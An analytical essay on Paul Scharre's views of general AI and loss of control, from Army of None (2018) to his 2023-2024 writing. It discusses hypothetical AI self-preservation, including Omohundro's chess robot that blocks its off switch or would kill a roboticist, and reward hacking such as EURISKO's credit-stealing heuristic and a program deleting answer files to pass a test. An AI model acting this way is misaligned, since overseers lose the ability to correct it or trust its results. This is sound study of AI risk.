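# Paul Scharre on general AI, loss of control and existential risk

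## Paul Scharre, his book and the case for fearing general AI

Paul Scharre is an American defense analyst known for his work on autonomous weapons, which search for, choose and attack targets without a person's approval. He served in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion, with several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. He told Time that when he saw a bomb squad send a little robot to defuse a bomb, "the light bulb went on in my head." He later worked at the Pentagon. According to his official biography at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), he led the working group there that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which does not ban autonomous weapons. He left the department in 2013 for CNAS, a Washington think tank, where he is now executive vice president.

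Most of Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) concerns weapons that armies already have or could soon build, and its main question is whether machines should make life-and-death decisions in war. The introduction opens with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 distrusted an early-warning system that showed five American missiles on their way. Petrov was right, as sunlight on cloud tops had triggered a false alarm from the satellites. Scharre writes that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do. He treats it as settled that militaries will use AI, but considers how they use it an open choice. According to civilresistance.info's summary of the book, he thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is impossible and argues for a minimum of human involvement.

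The fourth part of the book, "Flash War", is about speed. Scharre starts with stock trading, where algorithms have set off crashes faster than anyone could step in, and asks what would happen if rival states' weapons interacted in the same way. In chapter 14 he judges it unlikely that a physical war would spiral out of control in seconds, since missiles take time to move, but he calls a "flash cyberwar" a real possibility. Stock exchanges have automatic circuit breakers for sudden crashes. A human circuit breaker is a limit beyond which an automated system cannot continue until a person acts. Bob Work, a deputy secretary of defense, told Scharre that he saw a role for one in managing swarms of robots. Scharre objects that the swarm might be out of contact, or that the fault itself might keep it from accepting the command. In either case people would have lost control, because they could no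 longer correct, limit or stop a system that was doing harm. Chapter 15, "Summoning the Demon", fits at the end of this part because it moves from machines that are too fast for people to stop to machines that might be too clever.

### General AI, and when experts expected it

The AI of 2018 was narrow AI. A narrow system performs well in one domain, sometimes far above human level, and fails outside it. In chapter 15, Scharre notes that machines could easily beat people at chess or go but could not enter a house and make a pot of coffee. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a hypothetical AI with human-level ability across the full range of cognitive tasks. Such a machine might step back to consider the context, as Petrov did. A superintelligence would far exceed human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Scharre argues that AGI is possible because human brains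 already have general intelligence, so if machine learning falls short, a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain should eventually succeed. Some researchers thought that supercomputers might be able to run such a simulation as early as the 2040s.

He reports that experts' estimates of when AGI might arrive ran from within a decade to never, and that a majority expected it to be possible by 2040 and likely by the end of the century. These estimates date from 2018, and the opinions behind them may be older. They match the results of a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. The survey defined this as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower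 bar than the full range of cognitive tasks. "A majority of AI experts" is a generous description of these results, since only 170 of 549 people replied, and 115 of those had attended conferences that the surveyors had organized or hosted. Among the hundred most-cited AI authors, of whom 29 replied, the median year for even odds was 2050.

Scharre does not rely heavily on predicted dates for AGI. He cites Andrew Herr, who studies emerging technologies for the Pentagon, as saying that people who place a technology 20 years away believe in it but do not know how it will happen. Scharre puts AGI in that category. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated an 80 percent chance of AGI within the next century and a 50 percent chance of superintelligence. Scharre says Armstrong's guess is as good as anyone else's.

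### The demon and the explosion

Scharre gives the case for alarm a full hearing, though he does not accept all of it and several of the people he quotes reject it. The chapter's title comes from Elon Musk, who was answering an audience question at a centennial symposium of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department on October 24, 2014. Musk guessed that AI was "our biggest existential threat", as Silicon Republic reported, and leaned toward some regulatory oversight. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* reports the rest of Musk's image, in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. Scharre writes that Musk was describing the creation of human-level AI, though in the quoted sentence Musk says only "artificial intelligence".

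In chapter 15, Scharre cites Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates alongside Musk. Hawking feared an AI that would redesign itself "at an ever-increasing rate" while slow biological evolution held people back. Gates was calmer. He expected that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but that a few decades later the intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern." The fears of famous people prove little by themselves. Scharre says the three are neither Luddites nor fools, then turns to the idea behind their fears.

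Scharre takes the idea of an intelligence explosion from the mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Scharre points out that people would not have to build a superintelligence themselves, because a "seed" AGI would be enough if it could build an AI slightly better than itself.

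Good's definition guarantees only the first step. If each new machine managed half the improvement of the one before it, the gains would run 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, never adding up to more than 2, and progress would level off. An explosion needs gains that do not shrink like this, and the definition does not ensure them. The speed is also uncertain. In a "hard takeoff" AGI becomes superintelligent within minutes or hours, while in a "soft takeoff" the change might take decades. Scharre reports that experts thought the soft version more likely, with the caveat that nobody really knew. The survey by Müller and Bostrom supports this, as the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of high-level machine intelligence and a 75 percent chance within thirty years.

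Scharre is slightly off in saying that Good first outlined the idea in 1964. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to a 1959 paper by Good, and quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control. Good was also less gloomy than the others in chapter 15. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

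### Strange goals

To explain why a machine far more intelligent than people might harm them, Scharre first rejects the explanation given in films. Skynet, the military AI of the *Terminator* films, starts a nuclear war because people threaten its existence. Natural selection gave animals urges to avoid injury and to reproduce, and would presumably have done the same for aliens, but there is no reason to expect a machine to have those urges or care about its own survival.

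Scharre turns to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for what a machine might pursue instead. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A superintelligence's intelligence would not make it kind, and it might aim only to play a perfect game of chess or make more paper clips.

Scharre's book quotes Bostrom as claiming that "any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with . . . any final goal," which omits Bostrom's qualifiers. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote "more or less any" both times. The quotation starts just after the first "more or less", and the ellipsis removes the second.

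Bostrom hedged because a very dim system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and a highly intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The thesis is therefore compatible with the view that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them, since a machine could be superb at planning without being rational in that fuller sense. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the claim concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard in practice.

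When Scharre concludes that a superintelligent AI "could have any set of values", a reader will easily take him to be forecasting what engineers might produce. But the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and it does not give the odds that a real system would be indifferent to people. This offers little reassurance, because Bostrom also thinks it is probably easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

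### The chess robot and its off switch

Indifference becomes dangerous through instrumental drives, which are aims that help an AI reach almost any final goal. Scharre lists four, drawn from an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro: acquiring resources, self-improvement, self-replication and self-protection. An AI does not have to become self-aware to have these drives. Chapter 15 also includes the best-known summary of the danger, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: the AI neither hates nor loves people, but they are made of atoms that it "can use for something else."

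Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, used a chess-playing robot to make the point simple enough for a nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, it should try to stay on. With invented numbers for illustration, suppose the robot would win 1,000 more games if it stayed on and none if it were shut down, and there is a 50 percent chance that its owner will pull the plug. Its expected number of wins is 500. If blocking the socket cuts the chance of a shutdown to 10 percent, the expected number rises to 900. The robot's goal counts only games won, so blocking the socket serves that goal.

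The same reasoning supports much worse actions. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, pointed out that nothing in the chess robot's goal counts against murder, so it would have a reason to kill a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it. It would also have a reason to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors. It would even resist an owner who wanted it to play checkers as well, because checkers would take time from chess.

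Scharre keeps Omohundro's proviso that all this holds "without special precautions", but he leaves out most of the steps in the argument. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute summary given in Memphis in March 2008, sets them out in order. A system that can alter its own software has a strong reason to improve it, since it benefits from an improvement for as long as it runs. It must then get its goals clear, or a careless alteration might change them. It also has a reason to remove inconsistent preferences, which waste resources. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. The process ends with the agent that resists being unplugged, which is the ideal agent of economics. It gives every outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

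The argument is weakest on how far real machines would develop in this way. Armstrong, whom Scharre interviewed, had examined this question with Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh in *AI prediction case study 5*. They split the thesis into a weak claim, that an AI could end up with such drives, and a strong one, that it very likely would. They judged the weak claim nearly certain, but the strong one needs assumptions that Omohundro had not established. People are intelligent without being maximizers of expected utility, and they get by without others endlessly exploiting their inconsistencies. An AI in the same position would face little pressure to become perfectly consistent. It might even judge the change too dangerous, since a strict maximizer sacrifices everything that its utility function leaves out.

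Scharre's wording goes slightly further than the strong claim. He describes the drives as subgoals that "any sufficiently intelligent system would naturally develop", where Omohundro had said "almost every". He also leaves out three exceptions that Omohundro allowed to the rule that a system will protect its goals. Two are unusual cases, in which a goal refers to its own stored copy or is too large to be worth storing. In the third, which is more realistic, a system might adopt a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, and show it to deter attackers.

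Bostrom's version of the argument is more cautious than either. Bostrom wrote that *many* intelligent agents are *likely* to pursue these aims, and disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug like those people feel. People don't have a drive to file a tax return, for example, even though filing is useful. Bostrom added that a program that can copy itself need not place much value on any particular copy, which makes the off-switch scene in chapter 15 less inevitable than it looks.

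Responsible Intelligent Systems objected more bluntly in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. This is a fair objection for the chess programs of the time, which had no representation of plugs or owners, but it does not apply to a system that plans in the physical world, and Omohundro was writing about a robot. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares conceded that the case for these drives had so far been mainly philosophical, and built a mathematical model in which the drives appear under simple assumptions. Scharre leaves the question open, but writes that if Omohundro is right, advanced AI is inherently dangerous, like the golem of Jewish legend, a powerful and stupid servant whose bumbling could crush its makers.

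### Getting what you asked for

The chess robot pursues the goal its designers intended, but designers may also specify the wrong goal. The machine may then meet the stated goal in a way they did not want, which is called perverse instantiation. Armstrong's example in chapter 15 is an AI instructed to keep humans safe and happy, which buries them in lead-lined coffins and connects them to heroin drips.

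Scharre grants that a general AI might understand that nobody meant this, but answers that its understanding might not matter. He quotes Bostrom, who says the AI's final goal is to make people happy, "not to do what the programmers meant". The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains more generally that a system that optimizes over many variables will often push the ones its goal leaves unconstrained to extreme values. If the goal covers safety and happiness but not freedom of movement, the optimizer will take away all of that freedom for even a slight gain in safety.

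Small programs had already done similar things. In 2013 a programmer described an AI that had learned to play old Nintendo games. In *Tetris*, where falling bricks pile up until the player loses, it learned to pause the game just before the final brick, which kept it from ever losing.

EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, was designed to invent heuristics, or rules of thumb, for playing a role-playing game. It was supposed to score each one by how much it helped to win, so that good rules would rise over time. One heuristic, H59, quickly reached the maximum score of 999. The developer found that H59 contributed nothing to play, but searched for other rules with high scores and entered itself as their originator.

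When another rule found a useful tactic and began to win, its score rose. H59 then detected that rule and listed itself as the source, so it received credit for the other rule's victories. H59 did this with each successful rule until it ranked first, having never failed, although deleting it would not have lost EURISKO a single game. Nothing in the program forbade this. The developer wanted heuristics that win, but the program ranked them by recorded credit, and the heuristics could edit the record.

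These two cases are good evidence that plain optimization finds loopholes in a goal, even without general intelligence. They aren't evidence for Omohundro's drives, because neither program tried to gain anything outside its game or resisted being shut down.

### The remedies of 2018

Scharre doubts that any set of rules, followed blindly, would avoid harmful results. Researchers on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and behavior match what people intend, had reached the same view and were trying other approaches. In one, Russell and others were working on machines that learn the right behavior by watching people instead of following a written goal. Such a machine would have learned that few people choose to live in a coffin. A team at Berkeley wrote in 2016 of machines that would learn "the right purpose as they go along."

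Other researchers worked on the off switch. They hoped to design AI from the start so that its programmers could correct it, or so that it was indifferent to whether it was on or off. If the chess robot were indifferent, it would count a shutdown as worth the same 1,000 games as staying on, so it would gain nothing by blocking the socket. Scharre warns that such designs are harder than they sound, because an AI may resist a change to its goal for the same reason it resists being switched off. Either would keep it from accomplishing the goal it has.

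He places this work within a wider philosophy, "tool AI". A tool AI might be superintelligent, but its designers would limit its autonomy so that it remained an instrument people used rather than an independent agent. Scharre finds the idea appealing, but Armstrong was sceptical, telling him that tool AIs "might not work" and that some might be as dangerous as general AIs. Scharre adds that tool AIs, of which EURISKO was one, could still slip out of control or meet their goals perversely.

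Armstrong's other objection is economic, and better tool design would not resolve it. Even if tool AI works, people must keep choosing it while competitors are free to build something else. If unrestricted AIs turned out to be much more powerful, Armstrong said, "I don't see tool AIs as lasting that long."

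## What Scharre concluded in 2018

Armstrong doubted that tool AI would survive competition. Others whom Scharre quotes in chapter 15 doubted that there was much to fear. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the Palm Pilot, ruled out both an intelligence explosion and an existential threat. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" irresponsible. Neither gives a reason in the words Scharre quotes, so their confidence deserves no more weight than Musk's alarm. Two researchers whom Scharre interviewed did give reasons.

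### Brumley's plug and Dietterich's limits

David Brumley, a computer security expert at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the fear of a self-aware AI to the fear that a car would start driving itself after enough miles on the highway. He said "there's nothing in the technology that would make it self-aware" and that these were still computers, which people could unplug.

This is a good answer to the *Terminator* films, where Skynet becomes self-aware, but not to Omohundro, whose chess robot does not need self-awareness. The point about the plug holds for a computer that somebody is watching in a known room, but it is weaker for software that can copy itself or do its damage before anyone reaches the plug. Brumley agreed that somebody might create software so "adaptive and unpredictable" that it got out of control and did harm.

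Thomas Dietterich, one of the founders of machine learning and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, disputed the idea of an intelligence explosion. He had written that it "runs counter to our current understandings" of how computational complexity limits learning and reasoning. Computational complexity describes how the work needed to solve a problem increases with the problem's size. For some problems, the work doubles with every item added. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. If designing a better AI is a problem of this kind, each generation of machines would gain little from its extra power, and the explosion would die out.

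But a machine may not need a perfect solution. In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer for policymakers, Scharre and Michael Horowitz give the number of possible positions in go as roughly a 1 followed by 170 zeros, far too many to find perfect play by brute force. Yet DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman play within three days by playing 4.9 million games against itself. Dietterich's argument is therefore stronger against a very fast takeoff than against superintelligence itself.

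Dietterich thought the danger of AI lay in what people let autonomous systems do, especially when "we put them in control of life-and-death decisions" and a bug or a cyberattack follows. He preferred to have the AI supply information and a person act on it, but he admitted that this does not work when events move faster than people can act, as on Wall Street. In war, he said, the wish to decide faster than the enemy leads to "speed of light warfare and speed of light catastrophe." Scharre reached a similar conclusion.

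### Why general AI might be a mirage

Scharre grants that people have reasons to worry about superintelligence, but he wonders whether their worry stems from the same old fear as the stories of Frankenstein's monster and the golem. He sees an "anthropomorphic bias" even in the idea of AGI, which is modeled on human problem-solving. The intelligence explosion, in which a humanlike machine appears, far surpasses its makers and leaves them as powerless as ants, strikes him as "almost too human".

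Where a fear comes from does not determine whether it is justified. The charge of projection fits Skynet well but fits Bostrom and Omohundro poorly, because they began by setting aside human motives, as Scharre explains earlier in the chapter.

Scharre's account of the history of AI is better supported. Armstrong told him that the technology's path had been "completely contradictory to the early predictions", because narrow systems were doing well in areas that people once thought impossible without general intelligence. These systems were taking on harder tasks, from chess to go to driving, and once a program matched the best people, it soon surpassed them. In poker, where players hide their cards, top professionals easily beat the best program in 2015, then lost badly to an improved one in 2017. In a talk at the Carnegie Council in May 2018, Scharre pointed out that poker programs win because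 they are very good at the odds and bet very precisely, not by judging whether an opponent is bluffing, as people do.

From this record Scharre forecast that the coming decades would bring many narrow superintelligent systems, in medicine, law, transportation, science and other fields, "like tiny gods ruling over narrow dominions." AGI, he wrote, "may prove to be a mirage." (The large language models of the 2020s broke this pattern, since a single model can do many kinds of task.)

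Scharre suggests that AGI "in the sense of machines that think like us" may be a mirage, but his definition of AGI requires only human-level ability. A machine could have that ability without thinking like a person, just as the poker program wins without thinking like a poker player. Scharre adds that people may never recognize such alien systems as "true AI". Micah Clark, another researcher he interviewed, said that anything practical stops counting as AI once it works. Part of Scharre's forecast is therefore about what people will call these machines, and no advance in ability could refute that part.

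Scharre was clearer about the machines themselves in *Highlighting Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2017), a September 2017 interview given a few months before the book came out. He expected the next 20 years to bring narrow AI that would surprise people by how capable and how brittle it was. He noted that AlphaGo could not play very well on a board of a different size. Over the next century, he thought it "very likely" that systems would learn across many domains. He called when AI would reach human level "the wrong question" because he saw no reason to make people the benchmark. He also said that a general-purpose learning ability would raise "significant long-term safety questions."

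Scharre thought broad ability was possible but distant, and unlikely to look human. There were already small signs of it. In the CNAS primer, he and Horowitz reported that DeepMind had trained a single system to do 30 tasks in a simulated environment, and that learning some of the tasks helped it with others. They listed progress toward general-purpose AI and progress on safety among the key uncertainties. They warned that the result could be "quite hazardous" if performance outpaced safety while nations raced to deploy AI.

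### Three conditions for a dangerous AI

Scharre writes in the book that an AI could be dangerous if it can do harm, has goals that differ from what people intend, and does not respond to correction. "General intelligence is not required", he adds, though it could magnify the risks. He was certain that future systems would have misaligned goals, given what EURISKO and the *Tetris* program had done. He also thought AI would probably be able to do harm, because people would hand it more and more tasks.

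The CNAS primer also describes a program that got a perfect score on a test by deleting the files that held the correct answers. Scharre and Horowitz imagine an AI that defends a network against malicious software, learns that people are a major source of it, and locks them out. In that case, pursuing the wrong goal would itself make the AI harder to correct.

Knight Capital's failure in 2012 shows that a system needs little intelligence to meet the three conditions. Scharre tells the story in chapter 13, before he states the conditions. Knight, a high-speed trading firm with $365 million in assets, started a new automated system when the stock markets opened one morning. The system broke large orders into small ones but did not register that the small trades had gone through, so it kept making them, more than a thousand a second, buying high and selling low. In the 45 minutes Knight's engineers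 took to halt it, the system made 4 million trades and moved $7 billion. Knight's net loss was $460 million, about $10 million a minute. Scharre calls the firm bankrupt, but cash from investors kept it going until it was sold.

The cause was mundane, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm. A technician had copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest the function. On August 1 (Scharre's book has July 31), a setting that should have started the new code started the old function on the eighth server instead, and the function sent out millions of orders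 to fill 212.

All three conditions held that morning. The router could do harm because it had direct access to the market, and Knight had no automatic limit to stop it when the firm's money was at risk. Its behavior differed from what people intended because Knight wanted each order filled once, and the old code could not detect when an order was complete. For 45 minutes, nobody could correct it. Scharre writes that the developers had neglected to install a kill switch, and the SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router if it went wrong. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its official Daniel Hawke said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned.

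The router was barely AI. It did not learn, and it had a goal only in the loose sense that a thermostat has one. The Knight case therefore strongly supports Scharre's claim that an automated system can be dangerous without general intelligence. But his conditions are so broad that a truck with a jammed accelerator and failed brakes would also meet them. An engineer could use the conditions to judge whether a machine is dangerous, but not how dangerous it is.

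Scharre addresses that second question only in a parenthetical remark about magnified risks, and the question deserved more discussion. Greater ability could worsen all three conditions at once. A more capable system can do more kinds of harm, find more loopholes in its goal and, if Omohundro is right, resist attempts to correct it. Knight's router was hard to stop because its owners did not understand what was happening, but it did nothing to resist them. Scharre notes that the damage stayed largely within one company. Cases like this show that narrow systems can be dangerous, but not that they could do as much harm as a superintelligence, let alone threaten human survival.

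### Advanced AI in military hands

Scharre considers it almost certain that militaries will use advanced AI. He writes that expecting otherwise would be like asking nations not to use electricity or the internal combustion engine for military purposes. One possible comfort he offers is that Bob Work, then in charge of bringing AI into the US military, told Scharre several times that he could not envision AGI in weapons. Work called AGI "dangerous" and said the Defense Department would be "extremely careful" with it. His model was Iron Man, with a person at the center of the technology, rather than the Terminator.

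Selmer Bringsjord, who led the cognitive science department and an AI laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, thought competition would override such intentions. He saw a "disconnect" between the Pentagon's view of machines as tools and the ambition of AI researchers, who he thought were aiming for human-level systems that could write their own code. When Scharre asked whether military AI should have limits, Bringsjord said his opinion did not matter because "the nature of warfare" would determine the outcome. If defense against an adversary's autonomous weapons required machines that act on their own, he said, "we both know we're going to do that."

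Bringsjord's prediction is mainly about speed, which does not require AGI. Knight's router, for example, was fast but unintelligent. A military that feared being too slow would have a reason to remove people from its decisions, but no obvious reason to replace them with a machine that has the full range of human abilities.

Work was closer to Bringsjord on autonomy in general than his remarks on AGI suggest. At the Carnegie Council, Scharre reported that Work and General Paul Selva, the second-ranking officer in the US military, wanted people in control for now but said that the United States might have to respond if competitors gained speed by removing human control. Scharre told MIT Technology Review in August 2018 that this was "the real risk", because if one country crosses the line, others may feel that they have to follow to remain competitive (Scharre 2018). He considered the outcome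 open. In *Killer Robots and Autonomous Weapons With Paul Scharre*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from June 2018, he called the history of weapons bans mixed. Two papal decrees did nothing to stop the crossbow, but the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked fairly well.

A careful military would still have to face other people's AI, and Scharre found little work on that problem. When AI researchers spoke of "adversarial AI" or "AI security", they meant protecting their own systems from attack. Yet he thought malicious uses were inevitable. AI tools were widely available, and a program that finds security holes to repair them can also find them for an attacker. The three conditions do not cover this danger, because an AI that a criminal builds to do damage may match its owner's intentions exactly and obey every correction.

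Scharre warned that a military that rushed into more autonomy could end up weaker. He writes in the book that in a world of adaptive malware, autonomous weapons are "a massive vulnerability, not an advantage", because a single piece of malware could give an enemy control of an entire fleet. He made the same point on the CFR podcast, where he said that automation "concentrates power in the machine." Hackers can already disable the brakes of an ordinary car, but somebody who hacked a fleet of self-driving cars could send them all to a new place. People are harder to subvert. Machines would obey an order to attack friendly forces, but soldiers who heard one over the radio would guess that the enemy had hacked the network.

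Scharre proposed keeping people involved as a failsafe and limiting autonomy so that a failure would not be catastrophic. In the book, he also called for physical controls in the hardware and cited Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, who suggested giving up some technologies if the risks were too great. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that autonomous weapons in cyberspace worried him more than those on the ground, partly because events there can happen in milliseconds. Nobody can step in that quickly, and in chapter 14 he had already called human oversight of a flash cyberwar "merely the illusion of safety." The remaining options are automatic cutoffs or, as Danzig suggested, giving up the technology.

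### Skynet and *Breakout*

Near the end of chapter 15, Scharre writes that he does not lose sleep over Frankenstein, Skynet or Ava, the robot in the film *Ex Machina* who leaves the man who freed her locked in a room to die. He does get chills from an AI without general intelligence, a neural network shown learning to play *Breakout* in a video DeepMind posted in 2015. In this Atari game, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a stack of bricks. At first the network moved the paddle almost at random. Each brick the ball knocked out raised the score, which reinforced whatever the network had just done. Within two hours it played like a professional. After four hours it discovered a trick that human players know, tunneling through the edge of the bricks to send the ball along the top, where it destroys them from above.

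Nobody had taught the network this trick, and Scharre stresses that it did not reason from any concept of a brick or a ball. It found the tunnel by trial and error, as the *Tetris* program had found the pause button, though the tunnel was good play and not a cheat. When machines begin learning on their own, Scharre writes, "we don't know what will happen", and people should prepare for the unexpected. In 2015 the surprises affected only the games. The CNAS primer notes that DeepMind's method played near or above human level in more than half of the 49 Atari games it tried, but it needed separate training for each one, and learning one game did not help it with the next.

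## How Scharre's view changed after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Scharre had expected separate narrow systems for law, medicine and science, but this single model could attempt work in all three fields. Over the next three years he came to treat AGI as plausible, found AI advancing faster than he had expected, and sounded more worried. But some of his warnings from those years repeat warnings he gave before ChatGPT, so the comparison has to start in 2019.

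### A race to the bottom

In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), Scharre wrote that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from humans. He argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that the country would fall behind in AI.

This can happen even if no country is close to a breakthrough. Scharre imagines a government developing an AI that can hack into its adversaries' networks and avoid detection. The first country to deploy one would gain a huge advantage, so a government that merely suspects a rival of building one has a reason to cut its own testing short. Testing is tempting to cut because it often takes more time and money for AI than for traditional military hardware. Even traditional hardware can fail unexpectedly. A group of F-22 fighters, for example,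 suffered computer failures on the type's first flight across the International Date Line.

In 2019 Scharre proposed mild remedies. He wanted more public money for safety research, teams to test AI systems by attacking them before governments used them, and less talk of an arms race. He also wanted the United States to discuss with China and Russia whether some uses of AI carried unacceptable risks of escalation or "loss of control". This was three years before ChatGPT, and he was referring to unreliable government systems rather than a machine that outwits people.

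He repeated the argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He wrote that there was no arms race, but that military competition could still cause people to lose control over AI, speed up warfare and encourage competitors to skimp on testing. In a later interview with the Carnegie Council, about six years after *Army of None*, he supported the claim that there was no arms race by saying that the US military was spending about 1 percent of its budget on AI, which he called "literally minimal". Such low spending is a good reason not to call the competition an arms race, but it is little reassurance about safety, because Scharre himself says that a mistaken belief in a race is enough to make people careless.

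### *Four Battlegrounds*

Scharre's second book, *Four Battlegrounds*, came out on February 28, 2023, three months after ChatGPT. It is about the competition among the United States, China and Europe for data, computing power, talent and effective institutions. Scharre repeats his reassurance about robots in a passage that Nash quotes in a *Land Power Library* review for the Australian Army's research center. This time Scharre says that people need not fear an uprising "or at least not anytime soon", and that the dangers from AI "today" come from malicious or careless people.

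The matching lines of the 2019 essay contain neither qualification. The qualifications limit the reassurance to the present, but they are weak evidence that Scharre changed his mind, since he had already granted in 2018 that people had reasons to worry about superintelligence.

A reviewer on the forum LessWrong found the passage exasperating and asked in *Book review* when the time to worry about minds smarter than human ones would be, if not now. The reviewer guessed that Scharre would answer "a few decades from now", and complained that he never seemed willing to extrapolate from recent progress to machines that could take over jobs they could not yet do. The date is the reviewer's guess, not Scharre's forecast, but it is reasonable because in 2017 he expected the next 20 years to bring narrow AI.

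The book's view of the danger of falling behind departs more clearly from the 2019 essay. Scharre warned that the United States "could cede military dominance" in AI to China if it moved too slowly. Hoffman (2023), in *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*, quotes that warning but thinks the book's clearest message is another warning, that fear of falling behind should not upset the balance between fielding new AI and making sure it is reliable. Siddarth (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, reads the book mainly as a plan for keeping the United States ahead, and objects that avoiding the words "arms race" does little good because arms races and advances in governance do not usually go together.

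The text supports both readings. But a government that accepts both of Scharre's warnings must move quickly and test thoroughly, and *Killer Apps* explains why competitors under pressure tend to give up testing. Scharre himself had therefore largely made Siddarth's objection four years earlier.

### "Not safe"

In June 2023 Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy's *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* (2023) that the most advanced of the new general-purpose models were "not safe" and that "no one knows how to reliably make them safe." He was now describing an unsolved problem in products the public already used, whereas in 2018 he had been certain that future systems would have misaligned goals and had drawn his evidence from programs that played games.

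The essay's central question is who will have access to AI. Until recently, Scharre writes, AI had spread easily, and anyone could find open-source models online. But large models such as ChatGPT were concentrating power in the few companies that could afford the hardware to train them. AI might end up controlled by a few, like nuclear weapons, or available to nearly everyone, like smartphones. If nobody can make the models safe, wide access increases the number of people who could cause a disaster, by accident or on purpose.

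That same month, in WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023), an article by his old university, Scharre said that militaries were concentrating on near-term issues and that he saw "some degree of wishful thinking about our ability to control AI systems". The article retells two stories from *Four Battlegrounds* that illustrate his concern. In the first, an AI sensor had a week of training to detect Marines. On test day, one pair somersaulted 300 yards toward it and another crept up under a cardboard box, and it detected neither. In the second, a program playing a boat-racing game never finished the race because it could score more points by circling through the same gate repeatedly.

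The sensor failed because it encountered something outside its training, and more training might fix that. The boat program did very well at the wrong goal. This is a perverse instantiation, like the *Tetris* program's use of the pause button, and a more capable system may be better at finding such loopholes. Neither example involves a general AI, so in mid-2023 Scharre was still explaining loss of control with the kind of evidence he had used in 2018.

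Scharre's tone had changed more than his evidence. When TIME asked him in 2023 how rapid AI progress made him feel, he said, "I don't know why more people aren't worried." He feared that adversaries or criminals would get hold of powerful systems. He also feared accidents in industry and with weapons, and said the weapons accidents "will happen". He admitted that this was a minority view among national security experts, who tend to put staying ahead of competitors first.

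He also told TIME that some AI systems might be "simply too dangerous to build or deploy", though he said nobody knew yet. In *Army of None* he had credited a similar idea to Richard Danzig, who suggested giving up technologies whose risks were too great. By 2023 Scharre was raising the possibility himself, and about AI systems in general.

### Regulating before the harm

Scharre's 2024 proposals went well beyond those of 2019. In the CNAS report *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), he estimated that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, companies could be training their most advanced models with about 1,000 times as much computation, or "compute", as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, then its leading model.

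Training compute for the largest models was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, take just under six years. Meanwhile, better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight or nine months, which gives another factor of about 1,000 in roughly seven years. Multiplying the two gives the report's figure of a millionfold increase in "effective compute".

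In 2018, Scharre had accepted the objection that AGI was one of those technologies people believe in without knowing how they will come about. With this projection, he could describe how companies might build much more powerful general-purpose systems by scaling up existing techniques, with no fundamental breakthrough and no government money. This probably explains much of his later change of mind about AGI. The projection does not show that AGI will result, however, and a million times the effective compute does not mean a million times the ability.

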